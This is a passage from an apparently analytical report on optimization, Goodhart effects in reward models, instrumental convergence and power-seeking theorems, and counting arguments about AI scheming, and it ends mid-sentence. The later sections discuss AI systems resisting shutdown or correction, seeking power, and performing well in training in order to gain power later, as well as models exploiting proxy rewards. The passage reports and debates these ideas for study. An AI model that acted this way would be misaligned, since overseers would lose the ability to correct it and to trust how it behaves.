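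The definition separates cases that score the same on Yudkowsky's measure. Ten coins that someone has turned to heads and left on a table have 10 bits of optimization, but they aren't an optimizing system, since a coin that gets knocked over stays that way. If the person comes back every hour to turn the coins to heads again, the person and the coins together are an optimizing system. Flint's definition also excludes a bottle cap, which some definitions would count as an optimizer because it keeps water in a small part of the space the water could otherwise occupy. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop outside the bottle doesn't return.

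Flint's main computational example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. Flint says the program will still reach the right answer if one overwrites the current estimate at any time, but this is true only for some new values. An estimate between 0 and about 15.8 leads to the square root of 2, but an estimate of −1 leads to the negative root, and anything above about 22.4 overshoots by more at each step and never settles. Flint does write that every basin has a finite extent, but this example shows that the limits are easy to overlook.

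Flint also suggests comparing optimizing systems by the variety and size of the disturbances they withstand, by how cleanly they divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and by how easily a tiny change could give them a new target. A ball rolling into a valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but a fence across its path stops it. Adding a robot programmed to bring the ball to the bottom lets the system get past the fence, but flipping a few bits in the robot's memory might make it carry the ball uphill. None of these three comparisons measures how hard the system pushes, and a basin can be wide while its pull is weak, as the worked example at the start of this report showed.

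The definition doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be, and it covers some trivial systems. *Defining optimization*, an undated page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, accepts that most definitions count anything with an attractor as an optimizer, even a simple, unimpressive dynamical system. The group is interested only in a narrower class, agents.

Optimizing systems are also easy to confuse with systems that merely repeat themselves. Flint says that a satellite in orbit isn't an optimizing system, because a push permanently changes its orbit, but later in the essay uses the same satellite as an example of a system that loops stably through its target states. The earlier statement is right, for the same reason that a frictionless pendulum has no attractor.

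### KL divergence and the fall in true reward

Researchers who train language models needed a number they could calculate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so RLHF is a natural place to look for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops reflecting what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target.

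Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how much of this training can be done against a proxy before the results get worse. Asking people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

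Researchers have measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the distribution of replies after optimization and the distribution before it. For each reply, one divides the new probability by the old one and takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over replies drawn from the new distribution. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

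One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. They calculated the KL divergence for this method from a standard formula,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (2.6 bits). Yudkowsky's measure gives an average of 4.9 bits for the same process if the original model is the baseline and the proxy's score provides the ordering. His measure is based on how high the chosen reply ranks, whereas KL divergence compares whole distributions, including the mediocre replies that sometimes win.

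The formula is exact only if the model never writes the same reply twice and the scores never tie, though Gao and colleagues treat it as exact in all cases. If the model can give just two replies, each half the time, best-of-16 will almost always return the better one. The true KL divergence is then 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Beirami and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound. The difference can be large for a multiple-choice question, but it hardly matters for long replies because repeats are so rare.

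The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, although the proxy's score kept improving. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two curves, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is how much the optimization helps at first, and β is how quickly that benefit declines. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n curve. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 replies. Best-of-16 achieves 79% of that peak. The gain would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion replies.

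Gao and colleagues chose the shapes of the curves by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence. In their best test, they settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve still fit. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, and they couldn't find a satisfactory curve for the proxy's own score.

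The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so researchers could predict the peak for a proxy of a new size. More preference data also gave higher gold scores. A language model with 6 billion weights started from a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. KL divergence therefore transfers well as a measure between models, at least for these two sizes.

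Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement, and also the same damage. For example, if training makes a model start every reply with a harmless word that it used to start with one time in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, more than that of best-of-60,000 sampling, although the replies are no better or worse. If training instead raises the chance of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.08 nats.

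They suggest the proxy's score as another possible measure, since both methods directly increase it. By that measure the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning still reaches a higher peak gold score. But proxy scores also have a drawback, because a new reward model can use a different scale.

KL divergence is an operational measure, in the sense used earlier, and it supports predictions within one method. KL divergences from two different methods don't support the claim that one system was "under more optimization pressure" than the other.

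### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the simplest, called regressional, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, so choosing replies with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy. The true reward gains less than the proxy but never falls, so this version can't explain the decline in the second half of the curve.

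Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from the extremal version, in which optimization produces replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimizing against it will produce answers that are longer than is useful. In the causal version, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers are both longer and better, so padding an answer adds length without improving it. In the adversarial version, the system deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

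Their account also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the replies change, so that the replies are less likely to stray far from its training data. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. With the constants above and d = 2.5, four rounds would add about 0.7 if the same term applied. However, Gao and colleagues derived the term only for the reinforcement learning curve and expected it to fail when the rounds become very short.

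Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. The experiments also use the gold model in place of a person, so they leave out any gap between what the labels record and what people want.

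### Rare errors and limited data

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy makes rare but enormous errors. The result depends on whether the distribution of errors is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

Suppose the chance of the proxy overrating a reply by more than t is 1/t². An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion replies. Suppose a model learns to write such a reply one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. It gains a million one time in a thousand, so its average proxy score rises by at least about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.02 nats, because 99.9% of its behaviour is unchanged. The average quality of its replies has hardly changed. Going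 further into the tail makes the gain in proxy score larger and the KL divergence smaller, so even a strong KL penalty can't prevent this kind of gain.

This can't happen with normally distributed errors. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the average error can rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The errors in the actual reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Their theorem about heavy-tailed errors therefore describes a danger that a future reward might have, such as one based on money or the number of people who see a post, but it doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

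The theorem also shows why limiting KL divergence need not limit danger. The two systems in the last example behave almost identically as measured by KL divergence, but one of them exploits the proxy's worst error.

Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They call the limit on KL divergence, K, a constraint on "optimization pressure". Their model treats replies as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality, with standard deviation σ, and lets a developer learn about them only through M comparisons. They prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

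σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM will be relevant, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of ln m. However freely a developer optimizes, then, the gain can't exceed what the comparisons reveal. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

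To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score for n up to 8,192. A curve based on the square root of ln M explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. It fitted far better than curves based on M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve based on ln M fitted about as well, so those data don't settle whether the square root belongs in the formula.

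This is closer to a formal model than the fitted curves of 2022, because the relationship came from a theory about selection and the experiment then tested it. But the bound levels off rather than falling. To show how closely a developer can approach it, Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected quality, so the theory limits how much quality can improve but doesn't explain why it can fall. They also tested only best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights existing replies, and left actual training to future work. That gap matters because reinforcement learning used KL divergence very differently in the earlier experiments.

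### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a related phrase for something much larger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is a good way to organize the argument that if a system begins to contribute to its own design, optimization power rises with its intelligence, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises as fast.

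None of the three quantities has a unit, though, so the formula can't be wrong. Whatever rate of progress someone observes, they can divide the effort by it and call the result recalcitrance. Even the shape of the growth depends on the scale used for intelligence. If intelligence doubles every year on one scale, it rises by the same amount every year on a logarithmic scale, and the formula doesn't specify which scale to use. The formula would become a formal model only if someone measured each quantity separately and predicted one from the others.

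Growth models from 2025 replace these terms with quantities that researchers can at least estimate. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling their efficiency doubles the rate of research, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

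The AI Futures Project's model, released at the end of 2025, separates the contributions of coding labour, computing power for experiments, and skill in choosing which experiments to run. These models depend on uncertain estimates, and past values of r may not hold once AI systems do the research. But unlike Bostrom's formula, which no observation could contradict, the models' forecasts can be checked against measured values of r.

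### Naming the feedback loop

In 2012 the post *How to measure optimisation power* asked whether there was a fully defined and agreed measure. One reply called Yudkowsky's measure "of little practical use", and Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems. *Defining optimization* states that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people in the field tend to feel that they "know it when they see it". It calls finding a definition a core research problem for Dovetail.

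Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) lists "optimization pressure" among suggestive names that can distort thinking. A commenter on the essay wished that people would more often avoid the word "optimize" and instead describe the feedback loop, including its steps, which quantity it raises or lowers, when it operates, whether it has the same effect each time, and what else it changes.

These questions are easy to answer for the experiments with reward models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the proxy scores them, and an update changes the weights, so the next replies come from a different model and may be further from the proxy's training data. Best-of-n sampling has no such loop, because all the replies come from the same weights and the proxy's scores are used only once, to select among them. This difference helps explain why a single KL scale doesn't fit both.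 The questions are harder to answer for the basin around corrigibility, where writers disagree about whether the agent, the engineers or training completes the feedback loop.

Another commenter admitted to confusing the informal idea of optimization pressure with the actual process of gradient updates, a mistake they had made dozens of times. They suspected that Yudkowsky had made it at least once and had become too pessimistic about AI as a result, but they gave no example. They had also come to value vague terms, which can preserve information that people would otherwise lose, as long as nobody equates the terms with the wrong mechanism.

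Others doubted that better wording would fix the problem. One warned that replacing a vague term with a precise phrase can make people think they understand something they don't. Another argued that "optimization pressure" is very hard to define, and that most people who try will give a definition that doesn't match how they use the term, even when their usage is sound. This commenter recommended asking for a typical example and checking each step of the argument against it. For instance, if someone says that unbounded optimization "wants to take over the world", the example might be a powerful AI system that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and so uses every resource it can reach to make them. A critic can then ask whether anything like current AI would want shoes in that way.

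## Claims about "most goals" and power-seeking

The example of the left shoes relies on an older claim that an AI system would have reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, almost whatever its goal. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and again in *Superintelligence*, under the name "instrumental convergence". A system whose goal is to make shoes, prove theorems or cure a disease can usually do more of it with more money and computers, and can't do it once someone switches the system off. Bostrom's list of widely useful means also includes self-improvement, better technology and the system keeping its current goals.

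The claim needs the word "almost" because a system whose only goal is to be off has no reason to resist shutdown. Bostrom wrote of means that help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Later writers sometimes drop the qualification. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) states that instrumental goals appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives".

Bostrom also moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.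 Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what "promoting" a goal means. If it means making success more probable, the account must also specify a baseline for comparison.

### Why "almost any" needs a measure

There are infinitely many possible goals, so "almost any goal" has no meaning without a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of goals gets. A standard puzzle shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of at most 2 centimetres, and a customer knows nothing else about them. If all side lengths up to 2 centimetres are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. But a cube with a side of at most 1 centimetre has a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, and the largest possible volume is 8. If all volumes up to 8 are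 equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

To tell which answer is right, the customer needs to know how the factory works. If a machine picks a length at random and cuts the cube to fit, the answer is 1/2.

Goals raise the same problem. Someone could sort them into those that favour the system being on, those that favour it being off and those that are indifferent, and give each class equal weight. A third of goals would then favour shutdown. Or they could list a million possible states of the world, only one of which has the system switched off, and treat each state as equally likely to be the system's favourite. Then one goal in a million would favour shutdown.

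### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues chose a measure and proved theorems with it. They wanted to make precise an informal hypothesis, for which they cite Omohundro and Bostrom. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, and its first author, Alex Turner, later wrote the essay on suggestive names.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ near 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

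The smallest useful example is a fork in a road. The left path leads to outcome A, which might be shutdown, and the agent stays there for good. The right path leads to a junction where the agent chooses between outcomes B and C, which are also permanent. If the rewards for A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent is patient enough to ignore what happens on the way, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The right path is therefore best with probability 2/3.

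Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on rewards being drawn independently. If a reward function makes the left path best, such as 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right path best. The swap turns each function that favours the left into a distinct function that favours the right, so at least as many functions favour the right as the left. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes, and the right path is best in four of them.

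"Most" has a precise meaning in these theorems. Every reward function belongs to a set containing all the functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. An option is better for "most" reward functions if, in every such set, at least as many functions favour it as favour the alternative. In general, this guarantees only about half of reward functions, but the share can be much larger in a particular environment. If going right leads to 999 outcomes and going left leads to one, going right is better for 99.9% of reward functions when rewards are independent. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. They note in a footnote that "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, though some may be more likely than others in practice.

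They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward at s, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets just for being where it is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, outcome A in the fork has a power of 1/2. For a very patient agent the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

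Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action keeps three final outcomes within reach and another keeps only two of them. The first action leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with probability only 1/3, because an agent that wants either of the two shared outcomes reaches it more directly through the second action.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

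The 2/3 figure for the fork depends on the assumptions. An agent that cares only about the next state would compare A with the junction, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. The rewards of B and C also have to vary separately. If reward depends only on whether the system is running, B and C always have the same reward, and the right path is best only half the time. If designers manage to make shutdown the most rewarding outcome whenever someone requests it, the right path is never best after such a request.

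The general theorems assume a finite world that the agent fully observes, with certain symmetries among its parts. Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetry needed for their results to hold at every discount rate is hard to satisfy. Their main result on shutdown needs a weaker symmetry but is about agents that maximize average reward over the long run.

The assumption that matters most for alignment is that a trained system is optimal for some reward function, and that no arrangement of the rewards is more likely than another. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they expected their key conclusions to generalize, and conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of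 others. Turner (2022) drew a stronger conclusion in a thesis abstract the following year, writing that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with people's.

Turner later changed his mind about the relevance of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to his post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and saying it presented "a cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions". He has also written that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward.

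His objection is that training uses rewards to determine how strongly to adjust the weights, and doesn't give the system a reward function to maximize. What the resulting system will pursue is a separate question. For example, in an experiment that Thorstad describes for another purpose, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. A theorem about optimal policies for opening chests wouldn't have predicted this.

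The theorems led to further results. Thorstad's earlier paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists several, including one about trained agents that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published in 2023. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had dropped the assumption of optimality and proved a result for any "retargetable" procedure, meaning roughly one whose choice of outcome can be changed by changing its parameters. In the fork, if swapping two parameters makes a procedure choose B where it used to choose A, the argument from swapping rewards works as before. The result covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and some that choose partly at random. Turner thinks this version is more likely to apply to real training. But "most" now means most parameter settings, and engineers don't choose those evenly either.

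### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection shows that the theorems have a version of the cube problem. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around the network but never leave it. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the fork, replacing A with four such states would make the left path best with probability 4/6, reversing the odds.

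One could accept this result, but then designers could make AI systems safe just by telling them about Dreamland. Or one could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, so their number shouldn't matter. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the method of counting states, which was also the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. I think the reply is right, because an agent that wants to make shoes makes none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about what the agent wants, which the theorem doesn't provide.

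He also argues that the theorems concern the wrong step in the argument for catastrophe. They support the claim that an agent with dangerous aims would resist shutdown, but not the earlier claim that its aims would be dangerous. "Power" in the theorems is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek that to save whales or benefit humanity.

Another objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these numbers are swapped, the values become a robber's, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements describe a criminal. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Thorstad says the same of a capable system that has learned about morality from reasonably good training data. This is a good reason not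 to treat the share of harmful rearrangements as a probability, but showing that training gives systems good values would take evidence about training. Thorstad offers some, reporting that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do.

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, tests the thesis with decision theory instead of Markov decision processes. It began as a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, which Gallow wrote on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, so the claim about catastrophe also led to research by people who doubted it. Gallow supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and asks what the agent would rationally do. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance and, in agreement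 with Bostrom, a bias towards keeping one's present desires. According to Thorstad, he also finds some tendency to keep options open. But a bias only makes a choice more likely, and Gallow points out that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

### What may survive

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals contains "at least an element of truth". The claim may not help much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

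The fork suggests why. The right path offers more outcomes than the left, but they are different outcomes, so an agent that wants A should still go left. If a third path offered a choice of all three outcomes and required no extra resources or risk, an agent whose goal depended only on the final outcome could do no better on another path. This holds for every such goal, so it needs no measure over goals. A real attempt to gain absolute power would use resources and might fail, so an agent would need a good chance of success before the argument gave it much reason to try.

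Researchers also dispute whether agents would preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. Others still build on the general thesis of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes it as its "central empirical-theoretical result" and treats people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goals, though it also cites Gallow's finding that random desires produce only biases.

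### Counting hidden goals

In a related argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) asked in *Scheming AIs* whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. If that strategy works, a very wide variety of long-term goals would lead to a high score, as in the previous section's argument about deceptive AI, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a more specific goal to get one. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than people and understands its own situation.

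The strict form of this "counting argument" says that there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser form, which says that training seem to have many ways to end in scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to expect otherwise. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He also warns that counting goals can neglect "the full power of the selection pressure" that training applies, some of which may work against schemers.

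Belrose and Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every new problem. By the logic of the strict argument, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalized.

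Solutions that generalize badly were also within reach of training. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by poisoning networks, as Scherlis and Belrose later did. These networks did no better than chance on new data, yet they were close in weight space to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new cases right. Training is therefore not equally likely to produce every function that fits the data.

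Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one, and which leads to paradoxes such as the cube factory. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle only to quantities that explain the others, as the length chosen by the machine explains a cube's volume. Belrose and Pope reply that goals would fail this test. They think a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that its "goal" is a description people give of the resulting behaviour. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's figure of 25% is higher partly because it assumes a system that already has coherent goals.

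### Counting programs or weights

Defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed that the argument doesn't work if it counts functions, but said his own versions had always counted ways of implementing them. Many different programs compute the same function, and simple functions have the most programs because a short set of instructions leaves more of the program free to vary.

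Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long and a computer ignores any bits it doesn't need. If instructions for addition take 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything, so there are 2^19,000 programs that add. A program that memorizes the 992 training answers needs about 14.3 bits for each answer, or 14,200 bits for all of them. That leaves at most 5,800 bits for everything else, including what it does with new problems. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorize by at least 2^13,200 to one, and this count correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

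The same kind of count can still favour schemers. A schemer doesn't have to memorize the right answers, because it can work out which answers will serve its goal, whatever that goal is. If it takes 100 particular bits to specify the goal of being helpful, and a schemer can have any values for those bits, schemers outnumber helpful systems by about 2^100 to one, other things being equal. In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes made the general point that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin".

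Other things may not be equal. Carlsmith notes that a schemer and a helpful system would both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so the schemer saves only the bits needed to point to the right concept. If that takes 10 bits, the ratio falls to about a thousand to one, and 10 extra bits of instructions for scheming would cancel the schemer's advantage. Carlsmith also guesses that the extra reasoning schemers have to do would hurt their performance more than their simpler goals would help it. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, but thinks this may be very weak evidence against scheming. He adds that the difficulty of learning to plan and deceive is irrelevant if the question is about a powerful AI system that can already do both.

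A critic of counting arguments pointed to an experiment in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level, because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. This is good evidence that training can pick out a goal from a few examples, but weaker evidence about scheming because, as Byrnes said, an agent like this is far too simple to scheme.

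For a neural network, the natural things to count are settings of the weights. Hubinger was willing in principle to count these, but said that nobody understands weight space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose replied that the correct version would use the actual distribution of starting weights, and that she wouldn't call this a counting argument because it doesn't rely on indifference. The volume estimates she later published with Scherlis use that distribution, but they don't compare schemers with anything else.

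Carlsmith's report also proposed experiments, such as testing whether models know they are in training, training models to scheme so researchers can study them, and setting traps that offer a model an apparent chance to escape. The results could change the 25% estimate even if no one settles how to count goals.

The dispute over measures continued in May 2026 with *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post that links to Belrose and Pope's essay. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one chooses the chord's endpoints, a point along a radius or the chord's midpoint at random. The post argues that sorting future AI systems by their goals is likewise only one of many ways to describe them, and can badly distort the proportions.

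A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable measure, unless someone built a lot of specific information into it. For example, of the random weight settings that would make a gigantic transformer superintelligent, only a vanishingly small fraction would also make it friendly. The post's author called an earlier version of this objection a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered the example with one from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the less it resembles how developers actually train AI systems.

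## Two earlier episodes: information theory and catastrophe theory

Most disputes about borrowed terms in alignment, including the one over counting goals, are still going on. Information theory and catastrophe theory were borrowed outside AI decades ago, long enough to see whether those borrowings worked.

### Shannon and the bandwagon

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave information a definition in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). It depends only on how probable each possible message is. If the probabilities are p1, p2 and so on, the average information in a message is

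H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and the result for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries 0.47. What the message means makes no difference.

Shannon used this measure to prove how fast data can travel over a noisy line. If noise flips one binary digit in ten at random, engineers can send data at any rate below 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per digit, with as few errors as they like. To get close to that limit, they have to encode the data in long blocks. The theorem therefore assumes a known noise level and someone free to design the code.

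The words soon spread to fields where nobody had checked such assumptions. Soni and Goodman describe the fashion in the chapter *TMI* of their biography of Shannon. In 1953 *Fortune* compared the theory to relativity, although Shannon had asked for a more modest opening to the article. One scientific paper suggested studying birdsong as communication in the presence of noise. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked his colleagues whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), the engineer John Pierce judged most papers published on the subject through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work.

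Shannon answered de Rosa in a one-page editorial, *The bandwagon* (1956). He wrote that people had exaggerated the theory's importance beyond what it had achieved, and that its prosperity could collapse overnight once they realized that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" didn't solve every problem. He described the core of the subject as a branch of mathematics, and said its main results were aimed in a specific direction that might not be relevant to psychology or economics.

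He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and called some early results promising. But he wrote that an application was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required hypotheses and experiments. He also asked his own colleagues to do research rather than exposition and to submit only their best work, after careful criticism.

One borrowing that lasted is a law of movement that the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954. Fitts treated the arm as a channel with a limited capacity and predicted that the time needed to reach a target would be

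T = c + k log2(2D/W),

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and c and k are constants found by experiment. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Halving its width adds one bit, and so does doubling its distance, so both should add the same amount of time. Designers of computer interfaces still use versions of this formula. It lasted because anyone can measure distance, width and time and find out whether the prediction is right. Its success is weaker evidence that an arm is a communication channel, because later psychologists derived much the same formula from a hand that makes a series of corrections, each removing a fixed fraction of the remaining distance.

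The idea that short-term memory holds a fixed number of bits didn't last. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller compared how many items people could repeat after hearing them once. They could repeat about nine binary digits, which is 9 bits, and about five words from a list of a thousand, which is about 50 bits because each word carries about 10. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks. Shannon's formula gave the correct number of bits in both cases, but that number depends on how many alternatives the experimenter put on the list, while memory depends more on what a person has learned to treat as one unit.

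### The cusp

The French mathematician René Thom set out catastrophe theory in a book in 1972. According to Deakin's *A New Way to apply Mathematics?* (2006), Thom first proposed it as part of an attempt to describe how an embryo develops its form. In this theory, a "catastrophe" is a sudden change in a system's resting state caused by a gradual change in its circumstances.

The most widely used case is the cusp, which adds two adjustable numbers to the worked example from the start of this report:

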